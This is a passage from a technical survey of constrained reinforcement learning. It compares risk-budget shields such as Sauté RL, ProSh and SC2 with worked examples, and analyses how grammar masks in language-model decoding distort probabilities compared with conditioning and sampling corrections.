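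Memory also makes the problem easier to solve. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard. With memory, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time, provided that the policy may exceed the limits very slightly. For every state, the algorithm computes the achievable combinations of expected reward and expected cost. The agent needs to remember only the combination it is aiming for, not its whole history.

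### Experiments with the recursive constraint

Ho and colleagues compared three approaches on several planning problems. The standard planner, CGCP, applies the limit only at the start. A second version of CGCP makes a new plan at every step, using an updated limit. Their own algorithm, ARCS, searches for policies that satisfy the recursive constraint. Each cell gives the average reward, then the share of runs that broke the recursive constraint:

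| Problem | Limit at the start only | With replanning | Recursive constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave rover | 12.00 / 51% | 6.12 / 0% | 10.00 / 0% |
| Tiger | −1.69 / 75% | −2.98 / 14% | −5.75 / 0% |
| RockSample, 4 rocks | 10.43 / 51% | 1.68 / 78% | 6.52 / 0% |
| RockSample, 7 rocks | 11.98 / 41% | 9.64 / 18% | 11.77 / 0% |
| RockSample, 8 rocks | 10.78 / 36% | 11.17 / 20% | 6.61 / 0% |
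| Three tunnels | 1.61 / 50% | 1.22 / 31% | 1.03 / 0% |

The rover results match the hand calculation. The same behaviour appears in the other problems, so it isn't limited to a specially built example. In the last problem, three tunnels lead to rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probabilities of 0.8, 0.4 and 0. The standard planner sent the rover into the most rewarding tunnel about half the time even when it had observed rocks there, while ARCS never used that tunnel.

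Replanning reduced the reward in every problem but one, and it didn't reliably prevent violations. With four rocks, it made both the reward and the violation rate much worse.

The violation rates measure a condition that only ARCS is designed to meet. The standard planner generally satisfied the limit it was given, which applies to the average over all runs. The table also doesn't show exactly how much the recursive constraint reduces reward, because ARCS is a weaker search method as well. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000, where it had no effect, CGCP earned a reward of 24.0 in RockSample with seven rocks after 1,000 seconds of computation, while ARCS earned only 15.3. ARCS may also never finish, but if it does, any policy it returns is within the limit and nearly optimal.

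### What a stepwise filter would have done

A filter can apply the same limits at each step. Suppose it uses the delivery drone's threshold rule, with expected cost in place of risk and the cheapest action as the fallback. The agent learns behind the filter and doesn't randomise:

| Example | Limit | Reward and cost with the limit at the start | Reward and cost with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
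| Two factories | 0.125 | 5 per hour, at most 0.125 | 10 per hour, 0.15 |
| Lottery | 0.3 | 14, 0.28 | 12, 0.185 |
| Cave rover | 5 | 12, 5 | 10, 5 |

At factory 2, the filter allows the fast setting because its downtime is only 0.1. This doubles the expected earnings but breaks the company's overall limit. At factory 1, the only option exceeds the limit, but the filter allows it as a fallback, so the filter can still operate where the sample-path and recursive constraints leave no feasible policy.

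In the lottery, the filter forbids squandering on both branches. The winner no longer chooses certain bankruptcy, and the plan's value falls by 2. Its value is 5.75 lower than that of the best randomised plan.

The filter lets the rover approach the tunnels but doesn't let it enter tunnel A after bad news. A rover trained with the filter learns that approaching is worth only 6 and takes the bypass. If an engineer adds the filter after the rover has learned the plan worth 12, the rover still approaches the tunnels and earns 6, as it does when it replans midway.

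In all three examples, the agent's plan with the filter is time consistent, because the filter leaves an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. But the filter ignores costs already incurred, just as the threshold on current risk did in the three-leg flight example. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a rule without memory can't always reproduce one based on the remaining budget.

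## Shields that carry a risk budget from step to step

A filter can account for the remaining risk budget if the designer adds it to the state. How the design passes the budget from one step to the next determines whether the filter can match the best policy under a policy-level constraint.

### Subtracting the cost already incurred

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) starts with a budget equal to the cost limit. It updates the budget almost as Ho and colleagues update the limit in their recursive constraint, but subtracts the actual cost of each step instead of the expected cost. If the cave rover hits rocks, its Sauté budget therefore falls below zero, even if hitting them was unlikely.

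Sauté RL gives the agent a fixed penalty n at every step once its budget is negative, but doesn't block any actions. Sootla and colleagues prove that standard algorithms can solve the resulting problem because it is an ordinary MDP. As n grows, the best achievable value approaches that of a problem in which runs must stay within the limit with probability one. In practice, however, n can be too large. In a double-pendulum task, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the limit, but values of 10,000 and above increased it again, which the team attributes to numerical problems.

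On the same task, CPO and a Lagrangian method both met the limit of 40 on average, but they favoured reward from some starting positions and safety from others. Sauté RL applied the limit to every starting position and achieved the best overall performance. Because the budget is part of the state, an agent trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 could also work with a particular budget afterwards. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

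Limiting the cost of every run is too strict for the volcano drone. If losing the drone costs 1 and the limit is 0.5, every dive exceeds the budget, so the drone always hovers and earns no reward. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) raise this objection in *PROSH* with a similar example. In their example, the best policy takes each of two actions half the time and has an average cost of 0.5, but one of the actions leads to a path that costs more than 0.5.

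### Dividing the budget among the next states

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent choose how much risk to keep for each possible next state. The limit applies to the total probability of ever failing. For every state, the designer first calculates the lowest achievable probability of failure from there, which is 1 for a failure state. The agent then starts with a budget q equal to the limit. At each step, it proposes a probability for each action and a budget for each possible next state. The shield accepts the proposal if it meets two conditions:

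- Every next state receives at least its lowest achievable risk.
- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the probabilities of reaching those states, is at most q.

In symbols, the condition on the average is

Σₐ π(a) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q

where π(a) is the probability of taking action a and q(s′) is the budget for the next state s′.

At the volcano, the agent has to divide a budget of 0.5 between the vents before the wind carries the drone to one of them. A drone that arrives with a budget of 1 may dive, and one with a budget of 0.5 may dive with probability 0.5:

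| Budget at north vent | Budget at south vent | Average budget | Best behaviour | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Dive only at the north vent | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Dive half the time at either vent | 4.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | Dive only at the south vent | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Rejected by the shield | – |

The saturated shields of Heck and colleagues give the same range of returns, but the designer has to pick one of the shields. Here the agent learns from the rewards how to divide the budget, so it gives all of it to the vent with the more valuable readings.

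The proof that no shield can be both strongly safe and strongly permissive doesn't apply here, because the agent declares its budgets for both vents before the wind blows. A policy that makes both dives would have to propose a budget of 1 for each vent, which the shield rejects. A stepwise filter can therefore match the best policy under the constraint if the agent commits in advance to how it will allocate its risk.

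The same rule solves the delivery drone's problem. With a limit of 0.095, the agent can fly east from 3A if it keeps a budget of 0.1 for 4A, because 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which is within the limit. When the drone arrives in 4A, it has enough budget to fly north. With a limit of 0.045, the agent can propose flying east with probability 0.5, which gives the best return, 6.85. A proposal never needs to mix more than two actions.

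On the three-leg flight with a limit of 0.2, taking the first shortcut leaves a budget of at most 0.111 for the second leg, because 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2. Taking the second shortcut as well would require a budget of 0.19, so the shield doesn't let the agent take it with certainty, but the agent may take it with a probability of about 0.12, which brings the total risk to the limit of 0.2.

In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli set a risk allowance for each time step instead of each state, as they do in their shield based on Gaussian processes. But the volcano drone reaches either vent at the same step, so such a schedule can't allow more risk at the north vent than at the south vent.

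### The safety and optimality theorems

Under the safety theorem, the total probability of failure never exceeds the limit, whatever policy the agent follows behind the shield. The proof shows by induction that the probability of failing within n steps is at most the current budget. For n = 0, this probability is 1 in a failure state, where the budget is also 1, and 0 in any other state. If the bound holds for n steps, the probability of failing within n + 1 steps is at most the expected next budget, which the shield keeps within the current budget. Because the guarantee holds for any policy, it also covers training, when the agent may make poor proposals.

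By the optimality theorem, the best policy behind the shield earns as much reward as the best policy under the constraint. The agent can follow any safe policy behind the shield by proposing, as the budget for each next state, the policy's actual risk from that state. The shield accepts every such proposal because this risk can't be lower than the lowest achievable risk, and its average over next states is the policy's current risk. The best policy behind the shield needs no memory beyond the current state and budget. It is also time consistent, because the shielded problem is an ordinary MDP.

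Both theorems depend on how the designer calculates the lowest achievable risks. Value iteration, the usual method, starts from zero for every state that isn't a failure and works upwards. If the designer stops it early, the estimates are too low, and the agent could commit to a budget that no policy can meet. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use methods that give a slight overestimate. They also require every state to have at least one action that is acceptable according to these estimates, so that the agent never gets stuck.

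As the overestimate shrinks, the best return behind the shield approaches the best return under the constraint, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. Without this margin, even a tiny overestimate can make the problem look impossible. For example, the lowest risk a drone can achieve from 4A is 0.1, so if the limit is also 0.1, an estimate of 0.101 would suggest that no policy can meet it.

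The designer must know the transition probabilities that affect safety, but doesn't need to know the rewards. As in the earlier Pac-Man shield, the safety model can leave out the dots or coins. Errors in the probabilities weaken the guarantee. If the wind carries the volcano drone to the north vent on 60% of its flights instead of 50%, diving only there has a risk of 0.6, not 0.5. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court and colleagues) also shows how to compute such a shield from a simplified model that merges states.

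### Large budgets for unlikely branches

The shield limits the average risk, so a large budget uses little of the total if the agent rarely needs it. Suppose a delivery drone has a failure limit of 0.01, and the wind carries it over a village on one flight in a thousand. A budget of 1 for the village uses only 0.001, a tenth of the total. The best policy may then include a manoeuvre there that always ends in a crash, if the reward is high enough.

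This kind of shield can also let the lottery winner squander everything. With a risk limit of 0.3 and a 0.1 chance of winning, the agent can propose a budget of 1 after a win and 0.222 after a loss, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.222 ≈ 0.3. The agent will choose this split if squandering after a win brings enough reward.

This plan is consistent because squandering is still the best action for a winner with a budget of 1. Following a plan consistently therefore doesn't guarantee that the plan is reasonable on every branch.

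A designer could forbid such plans by capping the budget of every state that isn't a failure, much as Gan and Mandal set a limit for each state. A cap of 0.4 would prevent the winner from choosing certain bankruptcy. But it could also lower the return, and it would rule out any state whose lowest achievable risk is above 0.4.

### Tests with a known safety model

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm:

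| Task | Failure | Limit on failure probability | States in the safety model | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | Using the fast rate on more than 20 of 40 steps | 0.001 | 462 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 9 × 9 | Entering a cell with a bomb | 0.05 | 81 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 15 × 15 | Entering a cell with a bomb | 0.05 | 900 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, two versions | Falling into lava | 0.01 | 400 | 200,000 |
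| Pac-Man, 15 × 19 | Getting caught by the ghost | 0.01 | Over 100,000 | 500,000 |

The shielded agent stayed within the limit on every task, both during and after training. On the colour-bomb and bridge tasks, it earned close to the maximum reward of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridge tasks, where the unshielded agent could walk straight towards the goal but the shielded agent had to find a safer route.

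The baselines were CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty on cost. Both seemed to learn the constraint, but neither found a high-reward policy on every task. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suspected that the strict limits were slowing the baselines down, so they repeated the comparison with a looser limit of 0.5. CPO then found the best policy for media streaming and the small colour-bomb grid, though much more slowly than the shielded agent. PPO-Lagrangian did not converge on either task. Neither baseline converged within a million steps on the large colour-bomb grid or the two bridge tasks.

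The shielded agent had an advantage over these baselines because its shield was computed from a model of the dangers. The tests also didn't include a shield with a fixed threshold, so they don't show how much of the reward comes from letting the agent divide its risk budget across steps.

### ProSh: a budget without a model

*PROSH* replaces the safety model with a neural network called the backup critic. For each action, the critic estimates the lowest expected cost the agent can achieve if it takes that action. A backup policy picks the action with the lowest estimate. The method limits expected discounted cost instead of the probability of failure.

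Without a model, the agent can't list the possible next states and their probabilities. It therefore attaches a budget to each action, and a fixed rule determines the budget of the next state:

next budget = estimated lowest cost from the next state + (action's budget − estimated lowest cost of the action)

The expression in brackets is the surplus, the amount the agent may spend beyond the minimum. Every possible next state receives the same surplus.

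If the proposed action budgets average more than the current budget, the shield sometimes substitutes the safest action. Suppose the current budget is 5 and the agent proposes an action with a budget of 8, while the safest action needs 2. Ignoring discounting, the shield takes the safest action with probability 0.5, because 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5. If the current budget is below the lowest estimated cost, the shield always takes the safest action.

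Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if every cost estimate is within Δ of the true value, the expected cost is at most

starting budget + 2Δ / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor for costs. (The proof in the appendix divides the starting budget by γ, which makes little difference when γ is close to 1.) Their experiments use γ = 0.995, so an error of 0.01 adds up to 4 to the expected cost, and an error of 0.1 adds up to 40. The cost limits in the experiments are only 5 and 10, so the bound is useful only if the critic is very accurate.

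Exploration weakens the bound further. If the agent takes a random action 1% of the time and the cost per step is at most 1, the formula adds another 134 to the bound, and the highest possible discounted cost is only 200. A designer can offset a small addition by starting with a smaller budget, but not one this large.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also compares the remaining budget with a learned prediction of future cost, but it offers even less of a guarantee. It lowers the probability of actions that seem too costly instead of blocking them, because the predictions may be wrong.

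### Why ProSh is optimal only in deterministic environments

ProSh's optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments. Each action there leads to one next state, which receives the action's whole budget. If the critic is accurate, the best shielded policy matches the best policy under the constraint, with a small addition to the starting budget to allow for the critic's errors.

The volcano example shows how allocating the budget this way can lose reward when chance is involved. The lowest achievable risk is zero at both vents, so both receive the same surplus and a budget of 0.5 each. The drone can then earn at most 4.5, whereas it could earn 5 by saving its whole budget for the north vent.

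An equal surplus can also prevent a reckless plan. In the lottery, the lowest achievable risk is 0.185, so the surplus is 0.115. The winner's budget is 0.05 + 0.115 = 0.165 and the loser's is 0.2 + 0.115 = 0.315. The winner can squander with a probability of only about 0.12, and the plan is worth 17.42, just below the best value of 17.75. But the rule doesn't prevent recklessness altogether, because the agent can still assign a large budget to an action it takes with low probability.

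To address the loss of reward, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest learning a "risk-worthiness" function that would guide how much budget each next state receives.

### ProSh on simulated robots

The team combined ProSh with TD3 and tested it on six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with three training runs per task. In the half-cheetah and Hopper tasks, a robot has to move fast without exceeding a speed limit. In the other four, a point-shaped robot or a car has to circle an area or reach a goal while avoiding dangerous zones.

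The baselines were two Lagrangian versions of TD3, CPO, a related method called FOCOPS, and PPO-Sauté, which combines Sauté RL with PPO:

| Task | Cost limit | Cost with ProSh | Reward with ProSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 10 | Always within the limit | Higher than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Sauté |
| Hopper | 10 | Always within the limit | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, lower than PPO-Sauté |
| Point Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a short time | Similar to CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Sauté |
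| Car Circle | 10 | Within the limit after a short time | Very slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, higher than PPO-Sauté |
| Point Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Lower than CPO and FOCOPS, much higher than PPO-Sauté |
| Car Goal | 5 | Within the limit on average, but not reliably | Slightly lower than CPO and FOCOPS, much higher than PPO-Sauté |

CPO and FOCOPS exceeded the limit on all six tasks. So did the Lagrangian methods, except for one that did about as well as ProSh on the half-cheetah. PPO-Sauté was consistently safe but earned almost no reward on the two Goal tasks. Sauté RL solves a harder problem than ProSh because it applies the limit to every run rather than to the average.

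ProSh's costs were far lower than its theoretical bound guarantees when the critic has even moderate errors. But the simulated robots respond almost deterministically to their controls, so these results are little evidence of how ProSh would perform when chance plays a large role, and the tasks hardly test the case in which an equal surplus loses reward.

### Several limits and nested limits

*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the budget method to rules written in CPCTL, a logic for statements about probabilities and sequences of events. A rule can combine several limits, such as one on collisions and another on running out of battery, and the agent then declares a separate budget for each.

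SC2 calculates which combinations of probabilities some policy can achieve from each state, because a policy may not be able to minimize every risk at once. A drone, for example, might avoid collisions by waiting and avoid an empty battery by flying straight home, but it can't do both. The agent may propose only achievable combinations. The calculation again requires a model of everything that affects safety. If the combinations are exact, the best policy the shield allows is also the best policy that satisfies the rule, and every policy the agent tries during training satisfies it too.

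CPCTL also allows one probability limit to contain another. The rule in the SC2 experiments requires that, with probability at least q, the agent always remains in states from which its chance of staying safe forever is at least 0.6. In practice, a person might take over from the agent when that chance is below 0.6.

Some reckless plans use more of the risk budget under this rule than under an ordinary limit. Suppose a drone reaches a canyon on one flight in ten and takes a shortcut there with a crash risk of 0.5. Under an ordinary limit, the shortcut counts as a risk of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Under the nested rule, every flight that enters the canyon counts against the limit, including those that get through, because the chance of staying safe has fallen to 0.5. The shortcut therefore counts as 0.1, which is the whole budget if q is 0.9.

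But a manoeuvre that always ends in a crash also uses 0.1, so the rule still permits complete recklessness on a sufficiently unlikely branch. Setting q to 1 would forbid this recklessness, but also every other failure, because an agent that has already failed has no chance of staying safe.

The team tested SC2 with q = 0.5 and q = 0.9 on media streaming, the large colour-bomb grid and two sizes of Pac-Man. The safety model for the larger Pac-Man has more than 100,000 states. The experiments ran on a laptop processor. The paper reports the reward for each setting but doesn't compare SC2 with any other method.

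## Masking words one at a time in a text generator

A large language model is a policy that writes text one token at a time. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the model gives each possible token a probability.

Constrained decoding applies an action mask to this policy so that the output has a required form, such as a valid database query. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the unfinished text and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The program masks all other tokens, just as the µRTS mask blocks illegal moves.

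A perfect mask allows a token only if a valid ending is still possible after it, much as the water-tank shield checks for safe continuations. It therefore permits all valid texts and no others, just like a zero-tolerance constraint on the whole output. But a language model usually samples its output instead of maximising a reward, so the probability of each permitted text also matters, and even a perfect mask can leave these probabilities badly wrong.

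### Two valid texts

Suppose a model starts with A (probability 0.9) or B (probability 0.1) and then writes one more token. Each start has only one valid ending, which the model writes with probability 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

The mask allows both A and B, because either can lead to a valid text, and then forces the valid ending. A constraint on the whole text instead keeps the model's own probabilities for the valid texts and rescales them to sum to one. This is called conditioning on validity:

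| Text | Original model | With the mask | Conditioned on validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with a valid ending | 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.009 / 0.099 = 0.091 |
| B with a valid ending | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.09 / 0.099 = 0.909 |
| Invalid texts | 0.901 | 0 | 0 |

The mask produces the A text 90% of the time, compared with about 9% under conditioning. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula for this gap. A valid text's probability under the mask is its original probability divided by the product of the allowed masses at each step, where the allowed mass is the total probability of the tokens the mask permits. In this example, the mask multiplies the A text's probability by 1/0.01 = 100 and the B text's by 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, while conditioning multiplies both by 1/0.099 ≈ 10.1.

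The mask therefore preserves the relative probabilities of allowed tokens at each step, but not those of whole texts. The B text was originally ten times as likely as the A text, and with the mask it is one-ninth as likely.

Some programs always pick the most probable token instead of sampling. With the mask, such a program writes the A text, even though the B text is more probable as a whole. This choice doesn't violate contraction consistency, because the program ranks texts in a fixed order, by their first token, then their second, and so on.

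### Staying close to the original model

Conditioning is the policy-level answer if the aim is to change the model as little as possible while ruling out invalid texts. The usual measure of change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new distribution Q over texts and the original model P, it is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / P(x))

where the sum covers all texts x. The divergence is zero if Q and P are the same and positive otherwise.

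Let Z be the total probability that P gives to valid texts, which is 0.099 in the example. The conditional distribution is P\*(x) = P(x)/Z for valid texts, so P(x) = Z × P\*(x). For any Q that produces only valid texts, it follows that

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) log(Q(x) / (Z × P\*(x))) = D(Q‖P\*) − log Z

The term −log Z is the same for every Q, and D(Q‖P\*) reaches its minimum of zero when Q = P\*. The conditioned distribution P\* is therefore the valid distribution closest to the original model.

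Masking solves the same problem for each token separately. Among all distributions over the allowed tokens, the masked one is closest to the model's distribution for that step. But the divergences add up over the text, and the smallest change now can force a larger one later. With natural logarithms, the expected divergence in the example is:

| | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
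| Mask | 0 | 4.16 | 4.16 |
| Conditioning | 1.80 | 0.51 | 2.31 |

The mask doesn't change the probabilities of A and B, so 90% of the texts then need an ending that the model would rarely write. Conditioning changes the first token's probabilities more, so fewer texts need such an ending. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total change the mask makes a "projection tax".

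A masked model can still produce the conditional distribution, because the mask blocks no valid text. It could learn that distribution if it trained with the mask in place and its only objective was to stay close to the original model. The distortion arises because the designer adds the mask after training, as the engineer added a filter after the car had learned to drive between the pillars. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask in place during reinforcement learning. It rewards complete texts and penalises divergence from the original model, so its policy also moves towards high-reward texts.

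### Weighting tokens by the chance of a valid ending

A program can also sample from P\* one token at a time, without retraining the model, if it can calculate the right weights. Let h be the probability that the original model, writing on without a mask, would produce a valid text. The corrected probability of a token v is

P\*(v | text so far) = P(v | text so far) × h(text so far, then v) / h(text so far)

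*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this formula from Bayes' rule and identifies it as a Doob h-transform, a standard way of conditioning a random process on a future event. In the example, A's probability is 0.9 × 0.01 / 0.099 = 0.091. A mask in effect replaces every h above zero with 1, so it treats a barely possible ending the same as a certain one.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) formalised this problem in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* and demonstrated it with a grammar that accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string starting with 1. They asked the language model Mixtral for a binary string ending in 1. Its output ended in 1 about 90% of the time without a mask but only 30% of the time with one. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the mask then forced it to write 00000.

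Calculating h exactly is impractical because it depends on every possible continuation. Park and colleagues propose an algorithm, ASAp, that starts with the mask's value of 1 and lowers its estimates of h as it generates texts. Suppose 0 and 1 are always equally likely. When the program writes 00000, the mask removes half the probability at each of the last four digits, so ASAp lowers h for an initial 0 from 1 to (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The probability that the next string starts with 0 is then (1/16) / (1/16 + 1) = 1/17, which is correct because only one of the 17 valid strings starts with 0. Real grammars have far more branches, and on some of the team's benchmarks the results had barely improved after 2,000 samples.

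### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, use a similar formula to make an agent safer. Their shield multiplies the probability of each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

Here P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy's actions in state s. An ordinary mask is the special case in which every action is either certainly safe or certainly unsafe.

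In their example, a car's sensors report an obstacle ahead with probability 0.8, and accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. To complete the calculation, suppose the other actions have the following safety probabilities:

| Action | Original probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Shielded probability |
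|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Accelerate | 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Brake | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Steer left | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Steer right | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

The products sum to 0.52, so the original policy crashes with probability 0.48. The shield lowers this to about 0.32. Yang and colleagues prove that, according to the safety model, the shielded policy is at least as safe as the original in every state.

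The car can still crash because the shield changes only its actions, not whether an obstacle is there. In text generation, the chosen token determines the next state, so weighting by h rules out invalid texts. The car's safety probability also covers only the next state, whereas h covers the whole remaining text. In the example with A and B, a shield that checked only the next token would rate both starts as safe and leave their probabilities unchanged.

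The shield still permits risky actions, so ordinary training could make a dangerous but rewarding action more likely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty of −log P(safe | s), calculated for the shielded policy.

### Correcting the mask by sampling

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, in which the model generates whole texts without a mask until one is valid. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about ten in the example. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2 of 500 texts were valid under a grammar for testing the database program SQLite, which implies about 250 attempts per valid text. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) wastes fewer attempts by recording invalid continuations and never trying them again, and its samples remain exact.

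Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead start with a text generated with the mask and revise it repeatedly, a method known as Markov chain Monte Carlo. At each step, the program rewrites all or part of the text with the mask in place, then randomly keeps or rejects the new version. The probability of keeping it depends on how likely both versions are under the original model and how likely the program was to propose each one.

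If the program rewrites the whole text each time, it always accepts a move from the A text to the B text, but accepts the reverse move with probability 0.01/0.9, or about 0.011. In the long run, this gives the A text its correct share of 9.1%, but after ten steps its share is about 34%. In the team's tests, a measure of divergence after ten steps was between about a fifth and a half of the mask's, depending on how the program chose what to rewrite.

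Sequential Monte Carlo corrects several unfinished texts, called particles, as the program writes them. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, repeat three steps:

1. Extend each text with a masked token.
2. Multiply the text's weight by the allowed mass at that step.
3. Redraw the set of texts in proportion to their weights, which tends to copy promising texts and drop the others.

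With ten particles in the example, nine start with A on average and one with B. Their total weights after the second token are 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 and 0.9, so the A text gets 0.09/0.99, or 9.1%, of the total weight. But with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, no particle starts with B and every text is the A text. The number of particles needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between the conditional and masked distributions.

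Loula and colleagues found that correcting the weights alone brought modest gains. With ten particles, it raised accuracy in writing database queries from 55.9% to 59.7%. Extra checks, such as running unfinished code on test cases, generally helped more.

Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, avoid checking every token in a vocabulary that may contain over 100,000. Their program draws a token, removes it if it is invalid and draws again. This gives the same probabilities as a mask but doesn't provide the allowed mass (the total probability of the valid tokens), which is needed to compute the weights. The program therefore keeps drawing until it gets a second valid token and estimates the mass as (1 − r)/(n + 1), where r is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one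 and n is the total number of rejections.

After A in the example, the estimate is 0.005 with probability 0.99, 0.5 with probability 0.0099 and 1 with probability 0.0001. The average is exactly the true mass, 0.01. The team compared this correction, using five particles, with masking alone:

| Task | Score without a mask | Score with the mask | Score with the correction | Seconds with the mask | Seconds with the correction |
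|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON documents | 0.683 | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 | 10.51 |
| Database queries | 0.530 | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 | 5.33 |
| Formal goals for a planner | 0.032 | 0.180 | 0.528 | 0.77 | 2.62 |
| Drug-like molecules | 0.150 | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 | 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.570 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 | 0.36 |

The correction took about three to five times as long and didn't improve the last two tasks. Lipkin and colleagues point out that the checks in those tasks are exact, meaning they never allow a text with no valid ending. Some of the large gains on other tasks may therefore come from avoiding dead ends that a perfect mask would have blocked.

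### Estimating the correction in advance

Even a mask that always leaves a valid ending can fail if the text has a length limit. A model writing JSON, a common data format, could keep opening brackets until it has no room to close them. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter mask that works backwards from the limit and blocks any token that leaves too little room for a valid ending. With four particles, the ordinary mask produced valid JSON 95.3% of the time and the stricter mask 100% of the time, at almost the same speed.

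They also estimate the chance of a valid ending with a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model trained to imitate the language model. On database queries with four particles, accuracy was 65.4% with the ordinary mask, 66.8% with the stricter one and 67.9% with the estimate. With a single particle, the estimate reduced accuracy from 59.8% to 56.2%. In a separate speed test, generation with the estimate took 3 to 10 times as long as without any constraint.

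In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) use an estimate called SHIM that takes less computation. They generate 1,000 texts without a mask and train a small model to predict, from the parser's state and the next token, whether the finished text will be valid. The model's predictions serve as h. On 14 grammars for short formulas, the simpler of their two full versions had an average divergence of about 0.04 from the conditional distribution, compared with 0.16 for masking and 0.35 for ASAp after 100 samples. It took 2.5 seconds per text, while masking took 3.0 and ASAp took 16.6. On database queries, it came closer to the conditional distribution than masking did in three cases out of four. The tests did not measure whether the texts were more useful.

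Other ways of generating text have the same problem. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) analyses it in speculative decoding, where a program drafts several tokens before the main model checks them. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) finds it in diffusion models, which fill in a text over several rounds, and corrects it with sequential Monte Carlo.

### When the distortion matters

A mask distorts the probabilities only if some valid texts lose more probability to forbidden tokens than others. If the chance of a valid ending were 0.01 after both A and B, masking and conditioning would both produce the A text 90% of the time. So a header that the model rarely writes causes no distortion by itself if every valid text must begin with it.

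For a task with one correct answer, a mask is usually better than no constraint. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a mask can't make a valid correct answer less likely if the prompt and the preceding reasoning stay the same, because it divides the answer's probability by numbers no greater than 1. For example, if the B text is correct, the mask raises its probability from 0.09 to 0.1, though conditioning would raise it to 0.909. This doesn't contradict the Mixtral result, because many of the strings that Mixtral wrote without a mask had the wrong length. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues had six models join the last letters of several names, and masking the final answer raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 percentage points. A mask on the reasoning itself can help or harm, depending on which lines of reasoning it removes.

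The distortion matters more when a user needs many varied texts. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues generated starting inputs for a fuzzer, a program that looks for bugs by running software on many inputs. The fuzzer reached 28.26% of the branches in SQLite's code with inputs from the mask, and 33.70% with inputs from the best version of their correction, which revised each input ten times. Revising each input only twice made little difference. The version with the best coverage wasn't the one closest to the conditional distribution, so closeness alone doesn't determine how useful the inputs are.

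A slow correction can also make results worse before it converges. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASAp produced correct solutions 38% more often than masking did on problems about binary numbers, where it converged faster, but 73% less often on problems about manipulating text.
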